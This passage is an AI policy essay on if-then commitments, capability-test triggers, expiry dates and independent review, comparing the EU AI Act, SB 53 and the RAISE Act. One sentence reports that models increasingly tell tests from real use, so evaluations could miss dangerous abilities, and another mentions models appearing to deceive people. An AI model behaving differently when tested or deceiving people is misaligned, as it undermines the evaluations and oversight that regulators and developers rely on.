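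An if-then commitment can appeal to people who disagree about the danger. Someone who thinks AI will never be able to help make a weapon should expect the commitment to require little more than the tests, while someone who thinks it will happen next year should expect the safeguards next year. If the safeguards take effect, the company can defend them by pointing to the test result, even if no attack follows.

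In *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022), the law professor John McGinnis opposed regulating AI to reduce risks to humanity's survival. He argued that the danger was neither imminent nor probable, so regulators could not tell which research was dangerous and would hold back useful work. He added that national rules might give rogue states an advantage and that nobody could verify compliance with an international ban. He preferred subsidising AI that poses no such threat, which he said would also build knowledge of the potential dangers.

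Triggers partly answer McGinnis's objection, because a regulator can test what a model does instead of guessing which research will prove dangerous. They don't solve the problem of verification, since a country that respects its triggers could still fall behind one that ignores them. McGinnis also wrote before ChatGPT. The break-in at Hugging Face has since made it harder to dismiss dangerous AI as a distant prospect, though the attack did not come close to threatening humanity's survival.

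Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, accepts some restrictions but wants them to address "specific measurable risks" rather than hypothetical ones. In his 2026 essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, he worries that broad limits on access to the best models would concentrate power in a few hands. OpenAI has a commercial interest in wide access, though Barak writes that his opinions are his own.

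Triggers based on tests fit Barak's rule well. The AI publication Transformer noted a similar overlap between if-then commitments and a proposal for evidence-based AI policy that would tie specific responses to specific abilities and demonstrated harms. But a company may be unable to measure a risk until the risk is already serious. Anthropic added biological safeguards to Claude Opus 4 only because it could no longer rule out the danger. On a strict reading of Barak's rule, it should have waited. It would be safer to count a failure to rule out danger as a measurement.

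A trigger fails if the safeguard takes longer to build than the dangerous ability takes to arrive after the trigger is met. Chris Painter writes in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* that tests of dangerous abilities are commonly used to decide when a company needs stronger information security, which can involve new hardware, buildings and staff. If this work takes 12 months, and models gain the dangerous ability eight months after passing an early warning test, a company that starts when a model passes the test will finish four months late.

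Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer, so that a model meets the trigger as it gets close to the dangerous ability. A larger buffer gives the company more time, but more models will meet the trigger without ever becoming dangerous. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, warns that such false positives "erode credibility" and create pressure to relax the standards.

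If the buffer is too small, the company must delay the model, but competition makes a promise to do so hard to keep. Mengesha says the companies' policies contain firm commitments to halt if the required safeguards are missing. But Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped that pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use, so the tests could also miss a dangerous ability.

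A trigger is also of little use if nobody has decided what to do when it is met. The LessWrong post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines triggers that people might have written in 2020, such as an AI model appearing to deceive people. It argues that models have now met or nearly met all of them, that nobody knows which safeguards are appropriate, and that companies should therefore pause. The point about safeguards is good, but the imagined triggers are weaker evidence, because anyone who chooses them today already knows what models have done. Commitments that people actually wrote in 2020 would be a fairer test.

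Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file time-stamped plans for a range of scenarios. Each plan would list its triggers, the actions they would prompt and the money set aside for them. A company could also post a bond that it would lose if it ignored its own trigger. If a delay would cost the company $200m and the authorities have a 50% chance of noticing a broken promise, any bond below $400m would make it cheaper, on average, to break the promise.

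### Forecasts that others can check

OpenAI warned about GPT-2 without saying when the harm might occur, and the British government did not make clear how unlikely its figure of 65,000 swine flu deaths was. Anyone issuing a warning can avoid both problems by publishing a probability, the period it covers and the size of the expected harm.

The case for a precaution should state how likely the catastrophe is, not just that it is possible. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers said AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. People who put the chance at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both agree with that statement, but the second group should accept much greater sacrifices to prevent the catastrophe.

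Nobody has good data on disasters that have never happened, so a single published probability can look more certain than it is. Publishing a range is more honest, especially if the warner also says whether the precaution would be worthwhile at the lowest figure. A regulator that publishes dozens of forecasts will also build a record that others can check.

The regulator should also decide in advance what would count as success. It should use the share of attempts that the safeguard stops in tests, along with a limit on how many ordinary users the safeguard inconveniences. The absence of attacks is a poor criterion because a useless safeguard will usually meet it. Companies may design the safeguard to pass the tests, so the testers need to keep changing their methods.

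### Expiry dates, reviews and sceptics

A law with an expiry date ends unless the legislature votes to renew it. This directly addresses the worry that early rules will entrench measures that don't work. It also partly answers Dickinson and Frazier's objection, since lawmakers can act now and still learn from experience. Martin Skladany similarly argues in *Adaptive AI Laws* that the law itself needs to become more adaptable, because lawmakers often don't know when to regulate a new technology. They may discourage discovery if they act too early or allow serious harm if they act too late.

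But an expiry date forces a vote on the precaution, and a quiet period before that vote may have made it look pointless. The legislature could then let a working safeguard lapse. To reduce this danger, the law should state what evidence, such as test results, will justify renewal. It should also say that the absence of harm alone is not enough reason to end the safeguard and does not prove that it worked.

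Some precautions survive renewal votes. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Congress created a federal backstop for terrorism insurance that would expire in 2005. Congress had renewed it four times by the end of 2019, although the government had never paid a claim. Insurers and property owners benefited from the scheme every year and lobbied to keep it. An AI safeguard would probably be harder to renew, because few people notice its benefit while the companies that pay for it notice the cost.

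Someone independent should also review the precaution afterwards. Quiggin complained that nobody did this properly for Y2K. It helps to appoint the reviewer before the outcome is known and to collect data from the start, including any needed to estimate the averted harm. The people whose decisions are under review should not choose the reviewer, as ministers did for Britain's swine flu review.

A government needs a sceptic before it spends money on a precaution, because a later review comes too late to save that money. The sceptic's job is to argue that the threat is smaller than officials think or that something cheaper would do. Quiggin wanted such people involved in decisions like those about Y2K. But the job can become a formality. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that people thought less creatively when somebody had been told to argue the opposite view than when somebody really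 held it. A regulator should therefore appoint someone who actually doubts the precaution and let her publish her reasons.

### Spending that is useful anyway

Some precautions are worth having even if the feared danger never arises. Barak recommends early detection of viruses, faster vaccine development and better protective equipment, all of which would also help in a natural pandemic. He expects freely available AI models to improve until companies can no longer keep dangerous biological information from people, so he thinks a model's refusals only "buy time" to build these other defences.

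Suppose a £100m programme would prevent 80% of a £10bn loss. If the programme has no other use, the chance of the loss must be at least 1.25% to justify the cost. If it also brings £70m of benefits in ordinary years, preventing the loss has to justify only the remaining £30m, so a chance of just under 0.4% is enough.

Safeguards inside AI products can also have other uses. According to a summary of Robert Wiblin's interview with Dean Ball, who worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, many problems need technical fixes similar to those for bioweapons. The summary's example is *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. A company that learns to recognise dangerous conversations about viruses may therefore be better at recognising a user in crisis.

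These extra benefits are easy to exaggerate, though, because almost any purchase has some other use. Some companies, for example, used Y2K as an occasion to replace old equipment. A fair calculation should count only benefits that people would have been willing to pay for separately. The same rule would apply to McGinnis's subsidies for safe AI.

### What the laws require

Three of the main laws on advanced AI contain some of these features. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and largely follows California's law.

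| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the strictest duties | More than 10²⁵ calculations in training, or a decision by the European Commission | More than 10²⁶ calculations in training and annual revenue above $500m | Similar to California |
| Published probability of harm | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Expiry date for the duties | None | None | None |
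| Regular review | The Commission must review the law periodically | A state department recommends updates every year | A new state office reports every year |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for later violations |

The amount of computation used in training is easy to measure, but it is only a rough guide to danger. Governor Newsom made a similar objection when he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 deals with this partly by requiring large developers to publish how they decide whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, and what they will do if it has. The companies choose those levels themselves. The EU's voluntary code of practice calls for similar commitments, and for estimates of when a company will reach the next level of risk. Those estimates are the closest any of these rules come to a published forecast.

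The three laws differ in the outside checks they provide. The EU's AI Office can test a model itself. SB 53 requires a company to disclose how far it used outside evaluators, but does not require it to use any. None of the laws provides for an official sceptic.

The state fines are also small. A company that would lose $200m by delaying a model has little financial reason to fear a $1m penalty, although it may worry about its reputation. The maximum European fine for a company with a turnover of €20bn would be €600m.

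Rubenstein (2026) argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* that unless Congress acts on AI, the states have a political opening, and perhaps a moral duty, to protect their citizens. If states pass more AI laws, they could easily include an expiry date and a stated test for renewal.

### A justification written in advance

The following statement shows how a regulator might justify one safeguard before the outcome is known. The rule and all the figures are invented. Politicians may not like to state in writing that probably nothing will happen, but doing so would give them a much better defence three years later.

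> From January 2027, companies must use classifiers to block help with biological weapons on any model that solves laboratory problems better than the average specialist. The test takes two weeks but the classifiers take about six months to build, so a company must start work when a model comes close to that score. The regulator estimates that without this rule there would be a 0.5% chance each year of an attack that used one of these models and did $50bn of damage. The classifiers would prevent only about half of such attacks, because some attackers would switch to other models, so the rule is worth about $125m a year and will cost companies $60m. The regulator's advisers put the yearly chance of an attack anywhere from 0.1% to 1%, and at the lowest figure the rule is worth only $25m a year, which is less than it costs. Even without the rule, the chance of an attack before the end of 2029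 is only about 1.5%, so three years without one will not show that the classifiers worked or that the danger was imaginary. Every six months, independent testers will attack the models with the classifiers on and off. The classifiers must stop at least 90% of the attempts that succeed without them, and must refuse no more than one in 1,000 ordinary requests and no more than one in 50 from working biologists. By the end of 2028, a trial with 1,000 novices and harmless materials will measure whether unprotected models help people do the laboratory work. A trial of that size should usually detect a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10%. The rule expires on 31 December 2029, and companies can then switch the classifiers off immediately unless it is renewed. The regulator will recommend renewal only if the classifiers have met these standards and there is good evidence that unprotected models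 give substantial help, either to the novices in the trial or to trained biologists. The legislature's auditor will publish all the results. A biologist who opposed the rule, arguing that attackers can use freely available models instead, will see the same data and publish her own assessment. The auditor will test those models every year, and if they become as capable as the protected ones, the regulator will have to explain why the rule should continue.
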